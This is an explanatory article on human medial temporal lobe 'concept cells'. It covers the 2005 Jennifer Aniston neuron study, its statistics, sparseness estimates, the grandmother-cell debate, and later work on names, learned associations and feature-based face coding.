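# Christof Koch, Itzhak Fried and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga on concept cells, and the comparison with AI models

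## The 2005 experiment and what an invariant response is

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person, place or thing. They fire when someone sees quite different pictures of it, and sometimes when they see its written name. They are in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a set of brain areas that people need to form new memories of events: the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy, Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried described them in the journal *Nature* in June 2005. Their best-known example fired in response to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and for years people spoke of "Jennifer Aniston neurons". Quian Quiroga preferred "concept cells", but that name caught on only in 2012.

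The finding revived an old dispute about how few neurons the brain needs to represent one person. It drew new attention in 2021, when researchers found that some artificial neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, respond to photographs, drawings and written names of the same subject. Both the dispute and the comparison with AI depend on what the 2005 experiment measured.

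### Recording single neurons in awake people

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Brain scanners pool the activity of millions of cells and cannot pick out one neuron's spikes. A researcher needs a wire close to the cell to record them, and no one would put such a wire into a healthy person's brain just for research.

Epilepsy surgery is the exception. Drugs fail to control the seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014). In some of these patients, surgeons can remove the tissue that starts the seizures if they know where it is. When scans and scalp recordings don't make that clear, surgeons implant thin, flexible probes deep in the brain, at sites chosen only for medical reasons, and wait for seizures. The patient stays on the ward for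 days, awake and often with little to do. Surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a version of these probes in which a bundle of micro-wires, each 40 micrometres wide, extends a few millimetres beyond the tip and picks up spikes from the neurons around it.

Fried was the neurosurgeon who operated on the patients. Horgan (2005), reporting from the ward in *Can a Single Cell Recognize Your Face?*, wrote that Fried founded the UCLA programme in 1992 and that more than 100 of his patients had since volunteered for experiments. Koch, who ran a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), joined him in 1998. Koch was looking for the neurons whose activity accompanies what a person consciously sees. Crick, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Consciousness and Neurosurgery*, argued that neurosurgeons could play a decisive part in this search, because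 monkeys cannot describe what they see and scanners are too coarse to pick out single neurons. Kreiman and Reddy also came from Koch's laboratory.

Quian Quiroga, whose background was in physics and applied mathematics, brought a method of spike sorting. One micro-wire usually picks up several neurons at once, so the experimenter has to work out which spikes came from the same neuron. His software first detects spikes as pulses that rise above the background noise. It then describes each spike's shape with a handful of numbers and groups spikes of similar shape, on the assumption that one neuron's spikes look much alike from a fixed position. Each group is called a single unit if it appears to come from one neuron, or a multi-unit if it mixes a few neurons that the software cannot separate. One sign of a single unit is that almost none of its spikes follow each other within three milliseconds,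 because a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. The team made the final classification by eye.

The sorting had a large effect on what the team could find. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga's supplement to the 2005 paper, explains that earlier UCLA studies set the threshold for detecting spikes at the start of a session. They usually missed neurons that were silent at that moment, and the most selective neurons are silent nearly all the time. The new set-up stored the continuous signal for later analysis and recorded from 64 electrodes instead of 16. Rey and colleagues give a later example of the effect of sorting, in which one wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% of them came from a unit that fired selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and this response was not visible in the unsorted spikes.

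### From categories to Bill Clinton

The collaboration's first result came from *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe* (Kreiman, Koch and Fried, 2000). Of the 427 neurons recorded, 14% responded selectively to kinds of picture, such as faces, houses, animals or famous people. A neuron that fires to animals in general responds to something far more abstract than the edges and colours that drive neurons early in the visual system, but it is not specific to a particular animal.

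In his doctoral thesis, *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition* (2002), Kreiman described a unit from those years that looked different. It was in a patient's amygdala, and it fired to three of more than fifty pictures: a black-and-white drawing of Bill Clinton laughing, a colour photograph of his face, and a photograph of him standing beside Hillary Clinton and greeting an actress. The third picture was in the set by mistake, since Kreiman had meant to show only one famous person per picture. The unit did not fire to George Washington, John F. Kennedy or the elder George Bush. Kreiman wrote that he did not know whether it would have fired to the word "Clinton" or to Hillary Clinton alone.

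Three pictures, one of them an accident, were only anecdotal evidence. The team saw a few similar cases, including a unit that responded only to the Beatles and another to the basketball player Michael Jordan. They then designed an experiment to look for such units systematically.

### The design

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, by Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, reports 21 testing sessions with eight patients aged 17 to 47. Before each testing session, the patient had a screening session, usually early in the morning, and saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, because they expected familiar things to activate more neurons. Each picture appeared on a laptop six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. To keep patients' attention on the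 screen, the team had them press a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face.

The team then quickly analysed the recordings, picked out every picture that had made at least one unit respond, and collected three to eight different views of each person or thing shown. The views varied as much as possible in clothing, size and angle. They ran the testing session a few hours later, hoping to still record from the same neurons. They showed on average 89 pictures of about 14 people or objects, along with single pictures of other things. In 18 of the 21 sessions they also showed written names.

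The researchers counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture came on and took the median over the picture's six showings. They considered the unit to have responded if that median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average baseline count. Because they used the median, strong firing on only one or two of the six showings was not enough.

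Quian Quiroga and colleagues call a unit invariant if different pictures of one individual, landmark or object activate it "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely", so a response to one picture is not enough. They measured invariance with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection.

The patient with the Aniston unit saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone. A threshold on the number of spikes starts too high for any picture to reach and is lowered step by step. At each step, the hit rate is the share of the seven Aniston pictures that exceed the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other 80 that do. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate. If the unit responds no differently to Aniston than to the other pictures, the two rates rise together, the curve follows the diagonal, and the area beneath it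 is about 0.5. For this unit, all seven Aniston pictures passed the threshold before any of the other 80 did, so the curve ran straight up the left-hand side and then across the top, giving an area of 1.00.

The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture drew more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with a tie counting as half. There are 7 × 80 = 560 such pairs, and the Aniston picture drew more spikes in every one.

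A unit that responded no differently to the Aniston pictures could still score well by chance, especially when the set contained only a few pictures. The team therefore drew 99 random sets of seven from the 87 pictures and computed the area for each as if it were the set of Aniston pictures. They classed a unit as invariant only if its area for the real set was larger than all 99 others. If the real set were no different from a random one, it would have the largest of the 100 areas about 1% of the time, which is the paper's significance level.

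### What the team found

The counts shrink at each step.

| | All units | Single units | Multi-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 343 | 650 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 |
| Invariant by the ROC test | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| Responded to a person or object and to its written name | 8 | not given | not given |

Most units did not meet the response criterion. Those that did responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures, or two to three pictures in a session. Of the 51 invariant units, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to food. Their ROC areas ran from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. A unit with an area of 0.76 is much less selective than the Aniston unit, since it responds more strongly to the wrong picture in roughly a quarter of the pairs. One unit with an area of 0.78 responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant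 "but also to other images", according to Quian Quiroga's supplement. The paper uses "invariant" for units that range from near-perfect selectivity to a clear preference.

The Aniston unit was a single unit in the left posterior hippocampus. It was almost silent before the pictures appeared, averaging 0.02 spikes in 700 milliseconds. When a picture of Aniston appeared, it fired about five spikes, mostly between 300 and 600 milliseconds later. UCLA's press release, *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), said the unit responded to 30 of the 87 pictures. This is a misreading of the paper, which prints the recordings for 30 pictures but reports responses only to the seven that showed Aniston alone.

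The neuron did not fire to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neuron for Aniston. Perhaps the couple counted as a separate item for this patient. In the same session, a multi-unit on the other side of the brain fired to the couple but not to Aniston alone. Two recordings cannot settle the matter, but the neuron's perfect area of 1.00 depends on treating the pictures with Pitt as pictures of something else.

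The Halle Berry unit, a single unit in the right anterior hippocampus of a different patient, makes a stronger case. Quian Quiroga reports in *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* (2013) that it fired to four pictures of the actress, three of her dressed as Catwoman (then her latest film role), a caricature of her, and the letters of her name. It did not fire to five caricatures of other people, seven other names, or 78 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. A row of letters looks nothing like a face, so no shared visual feature can explain why the unit fired to both.

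A multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus of one patient fired to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient took both buildings for the Opera House, so the team counted them as one landmark. The multi-unit also fired to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". The responses to the photographs could have followed either the patient's belief or the buildings' shape, since the patient presumably confused the two because they look alike. The response to the written name is better evidence that the unit did not just follow shape, but a multi-unit can include several neurons, so one could have fired to the buildings while its neighbour fired to the words.

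That worry is practical, because neighbouring neurons often respond to unrelated things. The micro-wire that picked up the Aniston unit also picked up the Kobe Bryant unit. Quian Quiroga notes that with poorer sorting, the team would have seen a single multi-unit responding to both celebrities. However, 30 of the 51 invariant units were single units, so the result does not depend on multi-units.

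### How far the numbers go

Chance cannot explain the 51 invariant units. At a chance level of 1%, one or two of the 132 responsive units should have passed the ROC test. The real chance level was probably a little higher, because the team tested only people or objects with at least one picture that had already met the response criterion in that session, whereas the 99 comparison sets were random. A unit that fired to one picture by accident was therefore slightly more likely to pass. Even at 5%, chance would yield only about seven invariant units. Two other analyses gave similar counts, with 55 invariant units when the team used single showings instead of medians and 49 with an analysis of variance.

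The pictures in a random set, which mixes faces, buildings and animals, resemble each other far less than seven photographs of one actress do. A neuron could therefore pass the comparison with random sets by responding to some look she has in most of her photographs, without representing her. The varied poses and clothes make this less likely but do not exclude it. Responses to written names are stronger evidence against it, and eight units showed them, six in the hippocampus.

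The way the team chose the pictures also limits the result. Nearly every picture in a testing session showed a subject that had driven some unit that morning, and many of the original pictures were chosen because the patient knew the subject. This was a sensible way to find rare neurons in half an hour of recording, but it means that 132 out of 993 is not an estimate of how often MTL neurons respond to things in general. And with about 90 pictures per session, no one can tell what else a unit would have fired to. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch later recalled, in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, that when they tested the Aniston unit again the next day with more pictures related to her, it also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

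Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found one brain cell per celebrity, though newspapers liked the idea. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or thing. The team gave three reasons in their paper for not interpreting their results as evidence of such cells. One was that some units responded to more than one person or object. Eight of the 51 invariant units did so, including one that fired both to the Opera House pictures and to Aniston with Pitt. Another was that the sessions were too short to test more than a tiny part of what a neuron might respond to.

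Their third and most interesting reason against the simple reading is that the experiment succeeded. If only one of the huge number of neurons in the MTL responded to Aniston, and it responded to nothing else, a test with a few dozen wires and 90 pictures would almost never match that neuron with a picture of her. But the team found such matches in patient after patient. Quian Quiroga later joked to Quanta Magazine, in *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), that with luck like that he should have given up science for gambling. It is much more likely that many neurons respond to Aniston and that each also responds to other things.

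## How many things one neuron responds to: sparse codes and grandmother cells

Many neurons may respond to Jennifer Aniston, and each may also respond to other things. Researchers measure how widely a neuron responds by its sparseness, *a*, which is the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds. Confusingly, a lower sparseness means a sparser code. "All stimuli" means everything a person can recognise, such as Aniston, the White House or a dachshund, and U is the number of such things.

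A grandmother cell responds to only one of the U things, so its sparseness *a* is 1/U. In a fully distributed code, each neuron responds to about half of all things, so *a* is about 1/2, and only the pattern across many neurons identifies a particular thing. A sparse code lies between these extremes, with each neuron responding to more than one thing but only a small fraction of them.

If an experiment uses only 90 pictures, neurons in a sparse code can easily look like grandmother cells. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a neuron responds to 100 of them, so that *a* is 0.5%. If the experimenter shows 90 of the 20,000 at random, the neuron has a 64% chance of responding to none and a 29% chance of responding to exactly one. About four in five of the neurons that responded would seem to respond to only one thing, although each also responds to 99 others that the experimenter never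 showed. A direct test would take thousands of pictures, far more than a patient can sit through.

### Estimating sparseness from a few dozen pictures

Koch's laboratory used statistics to address this problem. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch (2006) estimated how probable each value of *a* is, given the team's recorded responses. They treated each neuron as responding or not, using the criterion from the 2005 experiment.

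If a neuron has sparseness *a*, the probability that it responds to exactly *s* of *S* stimuli is C(S,s) a^s (1−a)^(S−s), where C(S,s) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *S*. Before seeing any data, Waydo and colleagues took every value of *a* between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. On that assumption every count from 0 to *S* is equally likely too, with probability 1/(S+1). Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the second, which gives the density of *a* after the experiment:

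f(a) = (S+1) C(S,s) a^s (1−a)^(S−s)

This curve peaks at s/S and has a mean of (s+1)/(S+2). For 100 stimuli it gives:

| Responses to 100 stimuli | Density of *a* | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 (1−a)^100 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10,100 a (1−a)^99 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 101 C(100,10) a^10 (1−a)^90 | 10% | 10.8% |

The first row shows how little we can learn from one neuron. A grandmother cell in someone who knows 20,000 things has a sparseness of 0.005%. If the one thing it responds to is not among the 100 pictures, the mean estimate is 1%, which is 200 times too high.

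Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled all the units in a session. They calculated the joint probability of two counts: how many units responded to at least one picture, and how many pictures made at least one unit respond. This gave one curve per session. They averaged the curves from 34 sessions, which covered 1,425 units in 11 patients. The average curve peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%. The mean rises to 1.2% if the threshold for a response is lowered from five standard deviations above baseline to three. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

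They assumed that the MTL has about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical object would activate some 5 million neurons, and each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

The second figure depends heavily on what the neurons do. Waydo and colleagues pointed out that the neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar, rather than what it is. In that case the relevant U would be the few hundred things this memory system is tracking, and each neuron might respond to only one or a few of them.

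### One kind of neuron or two

The estimate also assumes that all the recorded neurons have the same sparseness, and the team's own data cast doubt on this. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a unit tested with 88 pictures has a 38% chance of responding to at least one, so about 15.9 of the 42 units in an average session should respond, but the team found 7.9. The prediction for the number of pictures that drew a response was much closer, at 17.9 compared with the 16.4 found.

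A lower value of *a* does not help. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the Pennsylvania State University physicists Collins and Jin calculated that 0.23% gives about the right number of responsive units (7.7) but only 8.1 effective pictures, half the real number. The responses came from fewer units than the model allows, and each responded to more pictures.

Collins and Jin dropped the premise and fitted two populations, one that responds to a few per cent of pictures and another that responds to almost none. Their first fit had a weak basis because they probably misread a count. They assumed that 51 of the 132 responsive units from 2005 had responded to only one picture, but 51 is the number of invariant units, some of which responded to more than one person or object.

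The later fit by Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, does not have this problem. They used recordings that Florian Mormann, Koch, Fried and others published in 2008, with a full count of how many units responded to none, one, two or more of about 97 pictures. The table gives the counts for the 1,194 hippocampal units and the numbers each fitted model predicts.

| Pictures that a unit responded to | Units found | Predicted with one sparseness | Predicted with two populations |
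|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 925 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 236 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

If every unit had the same sparseness of 0.26%, only about three units should have responded to three or more pictures, but 32 did. The two-population model, in which 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% respond to about 0.1%, fits well. Magyar and Collins also tried a model in which the second population never responds, but it produces too few units that respond exactly once.

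The two-population fit establishes that most units are far more selective than the average of 0.54% suggests, while a small minority are much less selective. The less selective units are also easier to detect, so they make up 6% of the hippocampal units but more than a third of those that responded to anything. The data cannot distinguish two populations from a spread of values, and in the parahippocampal gyrus even two populations fit poorly. The populations also may not be different types of cell, since a neuron that does not respond to film stars might respond readily to tunes.

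Neurons that never fire during a session are missing from all these counts. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode, a probe made of four wires, in the hippocampus. Their own electrodes typically yielded one to five units each. If the silent neurons belong to the same code but their item was never shown, they should count among the neurons that did not respond, and the true sparseness is lower. Collins and Jin estimate the correction at a factor of about 30, which is rough because they applied the tetrode estimate to single wires. The bias runs the other way if some recorded neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, their mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

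### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 1967, before the term "grandmother cell" existed, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, objects and other complex things. Two years later, Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a fictional surgeon who removed the several thousand neurons that represented a patient's mother, then went on to neurons for grandmothers. In 1972, Horace Barlow argued that the highest levels of the brain represent things by the activity of relatively few neurons, each of which "says a lot when it is active".

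The 2005 team took a position close to Barlow's. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues stated it in the title of their 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. Their main numerical support was the estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 items.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks critics like these attack a theory nobody holds. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he defended localist coding, in which each neuron "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. Many neurons may code for the same thing, as they did in Lettvin's story, so the 2005 team's luck in finding an Aniston neuron is evidence only against the version with a single neuron per person. The theory also covers only familiar things, so it is not refuted by the common objection that the brain has too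 few neurons for every possible face. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers adds that sympathetic researchers have held this version from the start.

The word "directly" in Bowers's definition affects how to interpret the evidence. A neuron could fire to a second person because that person brings the first to mind, without being part of the second person's code. Counting responses would then overstate how many things the neuron represents. But a defender of grandmother cells can explain away almost any second response this way. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, make the related argument that localists have trouble specifying which set of things a unit represents. They also argue that Bowers takes too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can include very selective neurons.

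Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, goes further than Bowers, arguing that grandmother cells are widespread. Roy defines them by their abstraction. Each stands for a complex concept however it is presented, and other parts of the brain can use the cell's output without interpreting a pattern spread over hundreds of thousands of cells. Categories are concepts too, so Roy counts neurons that respond to animals or houses in general. By this definition a grandmother cell can respond to thousands of different things, and no measurement of sparseness could refute Roy's claim. Roy also repeats an estimate that 40% of MTL cells have such explicit responses. That is close to the share of *responsive* units that were invariant in 2005 (51 of 132), but invariant units made up only 5% of all recorded units.

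An older objection is that grandmother cells waste neurons. N of them can distinguish only N things, while N neurons in a distributed code have 2^N possible patterns. Collins and Jin accept this for neurons that describe incoming pictures, which might show anything. They argue that memory is different because the brain has to store what it knows about each thing in synapses, the connections between neurons, at roughly one bit per synapse. If knowledge of one person takes 10,000 bits, then knowledge of 5,000 people takes 50 million synapses. A neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so any code needs 5,000 neurons to store this, and using one neuron per person requires no more. The argument shows that a brain could have grandmother cells without needing extra neurons, but it isn't evidence that ours does.

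The recordings do not settle how many things one neuron responds to, because the answer depends on the sparseness of the responses and the number of things a person knows, and no one knows either number well. After allowing for units that contain two neurons, Magyar and Collins estimate a sparseness of 0.06% for the quiet majority of neurons in the hippocampus. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, each of these neurons responds to 6 to 18 of them, far fewer than 50 to 150 but still more than one. Magyar and Collins think a million concepts is more realistic, since the hippocampus also stores memories of individual events. The same sparseness then gives 600 per neuron, or fewer if one picture brings several concepts to mind at once. Correcting for silent neurons lowers these estimates. Dividing 0.06% by 30 gives 0.002%, which is less than one thing per neuron out of 30,000, but 20 out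 of a million.

The less selective 6% would each respond to hundreds of things at 2.6%, so they can't be grandmother cells in Bowers's sense unless nearly all of those responses are indirect. A strict grandmother code remains possible but unproven for the quiet majority.

### Why another team found 26%

For *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) recorded 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, which encoded 26% of the objects on average. In the hippocampus, 28% of the neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, for a total of 46%. In the data of Magyar and Collins, only 15% of hippocampal units responded to anything.

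Valdez and colleagues suspected that repeated viewing makes neurons more selective, so they had patients tell objects apart in a single session that was closer to everyday viewing. In 2005, patients saw each picture six times. Repetition might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The hippocampal units that Magyar and Collins analysed, also with six showings of each picture, responded to 0.26% of pictures on average. To explain the whole gap, repetition would have had to make the neurons a hundred times more selective within one session. The use of familiar faces and landmarks in the earlier experiments does not explain the gap either, because Waydo and colleagues expected familiar things to draw more responses, not fewer. Valdez and colleagues may have happened to record neurons that respond to more pictures, but that would not be enough, since even the less selective population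 in the hippocampus responded to only 2.6% of pictures.

The criterion for a response is a more likely cause. The 2005 rule was meant to pick out strong, reliable bursts, so it excludes the weak responses that matter in the rival view, which Medical Xpress (2015) summarised as one in which "small responses from thousands of neurons represent knowledge". Loosening the rule from five standard deviations to three only doubled Waydo and colleagues' estimate, so a figure of 26% must include much weaker changes in firing. Some of those could be noise, since Waydo and colleagues found that below three standard deviations many apparent responses were random fluctuations.

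A neuron's estimated sparseness can vary widely with the measure used. One standard measure uses no threshold and divides the square of a neuron's average firing rate by the average of its squared rates. A neuron might fire no spikes to 50 pictures, two spikes to each of another 50, and ten spikes to one more. By a strict threshold, it responds to one picture in 101, a sparseness of 1%. The other measure gives 40%, because small differences among the weak responses dominate it. Magyar and Collins use this kind of case to explain why researchers who apply that measure to the monkey hippocampus report values around 34%. Page, in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices*, likewise denies that such indices count against localist coding.

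The same neurons could therefore produce both the 0.5% and 26% figures, but testing this would require analyzing one set of recordings with both methods. The 2005 criterion is better for identifying what makes a neuron fire strongly, so the lower figure is the right one for that purpose. The weak responses could still be useful to the brain if the cells receiving these signals react to a difference of one or two spikes and not only to bursts, but neither team recorded from those cells.

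## Whether the neurons represent concepts, visual features or episodes

A neuron can be highly selective without representing a person. It might respond to a type of face, or to one remembered event in which the person appears. Calling a neuron a "concept cell" is therefore a stronger claim than calling its response "invariant", because it implies that the firing depends on what a stimulus means to the patient, whatever form the stimulus takes. Such a neuron should respond to the person's spoken name as well as a photograph, and perhaps fire when the patient only thinks of the person.

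### Names, voices and thoughts

In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried added spoken names to the test. They showed patients three pictures of each person and the person's written name, and had a computer speak the name. Roy quotes two of their clearest cases. A neuron in the left anterior hippocampus fired to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired to Saddam Hussein's pictures and to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the session. The person did not have to be famous, since the science writer Carl Zimmer reported that some neurons fired to the researchers, whom the seven patients had met only a day or two before.

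Many of these early tests showed each stimulus only six times, too few to tell whether a neuron responds equally to each picture of a person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each stimulus 30 times. Of their 450 units, 35 responded, some to more than one person, which gave 47 unit-person pairs. The table compares stimuli for the same person, counting only those the unit responded to.

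| Stimuli compared | Pairs that differed in strength of response | Pairs that differed in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Two pictures of the same person usually drew the same response. This is a stronger result than invariance as the 2005 team defined it, because their definition allowed a neuron to respond more strongly to some pictures of a person than to others. Responses to names came later, and the unit responded to the pictures, the written name and the spoken name in only 28% of the 47 pairings.

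*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion from a larger and more recent set of recordings. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture in a session, only 86 (27%) also responded to the written name, and the team reserves the term "concept cell" for those 86. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal gyrus. The other units may respond to names too weakly to meet the criterion, or they may respond to something visual.

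Patients can also make these neurons fire by thinking. In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Moran Cerf, Koch, Fried and colleagues overlaid two images of familiar people or things and asked the patient to make one of them clearer by concentrating on it. A computer read the firing of the patient's neurons and adjusted the mixture in real time. The study involved 12 patients, according to Innovation Toronto, and they often succeeded on the first trial. In Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Koch gave the example that thinking of Clinton excites the neurons that respond to Clinton and suppresses those that respond to Bush. Since the mixture contained both images, the picture alone cannot explain which neurons fired more. But the chosen image grew clearer as the patient succeeded, so the effect of thought can be distinguished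 from the effect of sight only at the start of each trial.

Studies of recall can test whether these neurons fire without a picture. UCLA Health's *Mind over matter* describes an earlier study by Fried and others, in which cells that had fired during a clip from *The Simpsons* fired again when the patient remembered it. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while patients recalled the cells' preferred item, before its picture appeared.

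Mental imagery could still explain why a neuron responds to a name. Someone who hears "Oprah Winfrey" may picture her face, and a neuron tuned to that face's appearance could then fire. The late responses to names are compatible with this explanation. To tell whether a neuron represents the concept of Winfrey or her appearance, researchers need to know how it responds to people who look like her and to people the patient merely associates with her.

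### Why one neuron fired to two actresses

The Aniston neuron is hard to classify because it also responded to Lisa Kudrow. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, write that it did not fire to the rest of the *Friends* cast. They conclude that it represented an association the patient had formed through experience, rather than the cast as a category.

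Their interpretation is part of a theory of memory. Each concept has its own assembly, a group of neurons that fire together, and overlap between two assemblies represents an association between their concepts. If you meet two people at a party, some neurons that responded to one of them may begin to respond to the other. The assemblies act as pointers to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which stores what the people looked and sounded like. The assemblies themselves hold no perceptual detail. On this theory, the rest of the brain needs the firing of the whole assembly to determine whether Aniston or Kudrow is on the screen, so "concept" describes the assembly better than the single cell.

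The best evidence that experience creates shared responses is an experiment that Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried published in 2015. They had patients learn to pair an item that a neuron responded to with one that it did not, and within the session neurons began to fire to both. A neuron might fire to the second item only because it reminds the patient of the first, but then the response should come later. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that in about half of the cases the timing of the new response was statistically indistinguishable from that of the old one. Those neurons had probably changed what they respond to, so a defender of grandmother cells could not easily dismiss the new response as indirect. In the other half, the new response may still have come from the patient recalling the first item.

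No one knows whether the response to Kudrow arose in this way. Appearance could also explain it, since both actresses had fairly light hair on the show and the third female lead had dark hair. Arruda and Quian Quiroga give a better example, a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen. He doesn't look like an aeroplane, but he starred in the comedy *Airplane!*

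Another neuron they recorded responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played Rocky's opponents in *Rocky III* and *Rocky IV*, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. The researchers interpret this as another learned association. But Stallone is the obvious link between the two men, so an association learned from the films might be expected to include him. Some connection between two celebrities is easy to find after a neuron has responded to both, so a fair test needs a measure of association that does not depend on the neuron's responses.

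### Regions in a space of faces

In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues concluded that many neurons respond to the visual features of a face rather than to the concept of a person. They analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 12 patients, who saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities.

The team ran the same photographs through an artificial neural network trained to recognise faces and used the activity of its units to describe each face. Without using any brain recordings, they compressed these descriptions into a two-dimensional map on which similar faces lie close together. For each neuron, they plotted its firing to each photograph at that photograph's position, smoothed the result, and looked for regions where the neuron fired more than in 1,000 versions with the faces shuffled. On their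 account, region-based feature coding, the neuron responds to any face in its region, regardless of whose it is.

Of the 102 neurons that responded to several celebrities, 42 responded to people whose faces all lay in one region of a map of faces. Faces in the same region shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. A typical region covered between 2% and 10% of the map.

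Looks and associations are hard to separate, because the patients tended to rate celebrities who looked alike as more closely related (a correlation of 0.40). For 62 neurons, the team could check whether the celebrities that activated the neuron were unusually similar in looks, unusually closely related in the patients' ratings, or both. They were unusually similar only in looks for 16 neurons, unusually closely related but not unusually similar in looks for 6, both for 21, and neither for 19. The celebrities that activated the first 16 neurons were less closely related than other pairs, so the associations that patients reported cannot explain these responses.

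A region should also predict how a neuron responds to new faces. The team showed patients 144 photographs of strangers, some of which fell within the regions that the celebrity photographs had defined for 26 neurons. These neurons fired more to strangers inside their regions than to those outside. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. With computer-generated faces, 61 of 658 neurons had a region, more than expected by chance.

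In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) extended the method to photographs of 50 kinds of object and found regions for 89 of 874 neurons. One photograph was labelled "apple" but showed a room with pictures of apples in it, and the network placed it among the chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph. The team took this as evidence that the neuron responded to visual features and not to the category. But a person would also see a room in the photograph, so a neuron that responded to meaning might respond to it too. The neuron's response therefore doesn't fit the photograph's label, but it could reflect either visual features or meaning.

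In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026), Cao, Zhang and colleagues built the map from brain signals recorded in the visual areas of the temporal lobe that send input to the MTL. They again found MTL neurons that respond to objects in a particular region of the map. The team now writes of "perceptual and conceptual similarities", because objects close together on this map are alike in both appearance and kind. An experiment with such a map therefore can't show which of the two similarities the neurons respond to.

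### Which objections to the feature account hold

Arruda and Quian Quiroga suspect that many of the responses in the face study are false positives, partly because the patients saw each photograph only once. That is a good reason to distrust the response to any one photograph, but the study used ten photographs of each celebrity, and a region is identified from responses to many faces. Accidental firing to single photographs would therefore usually make a region less distinct rather than create a false one.

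Their objection to the weak threshold is better, although they misdescribe the rule as two standard deviations above baseline. Cao and colleagues counted a neuron if its firing differed among the 50 celebrities at the 5% significance level and its response to a celebrity was two standard deviations above its average response to all 50. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass the 5% test by chance, and 155 met both requirements, so up to half of those 155 could be false positives. The 2005 rule was much stricter, so the two teams may be describing partly different neurons.

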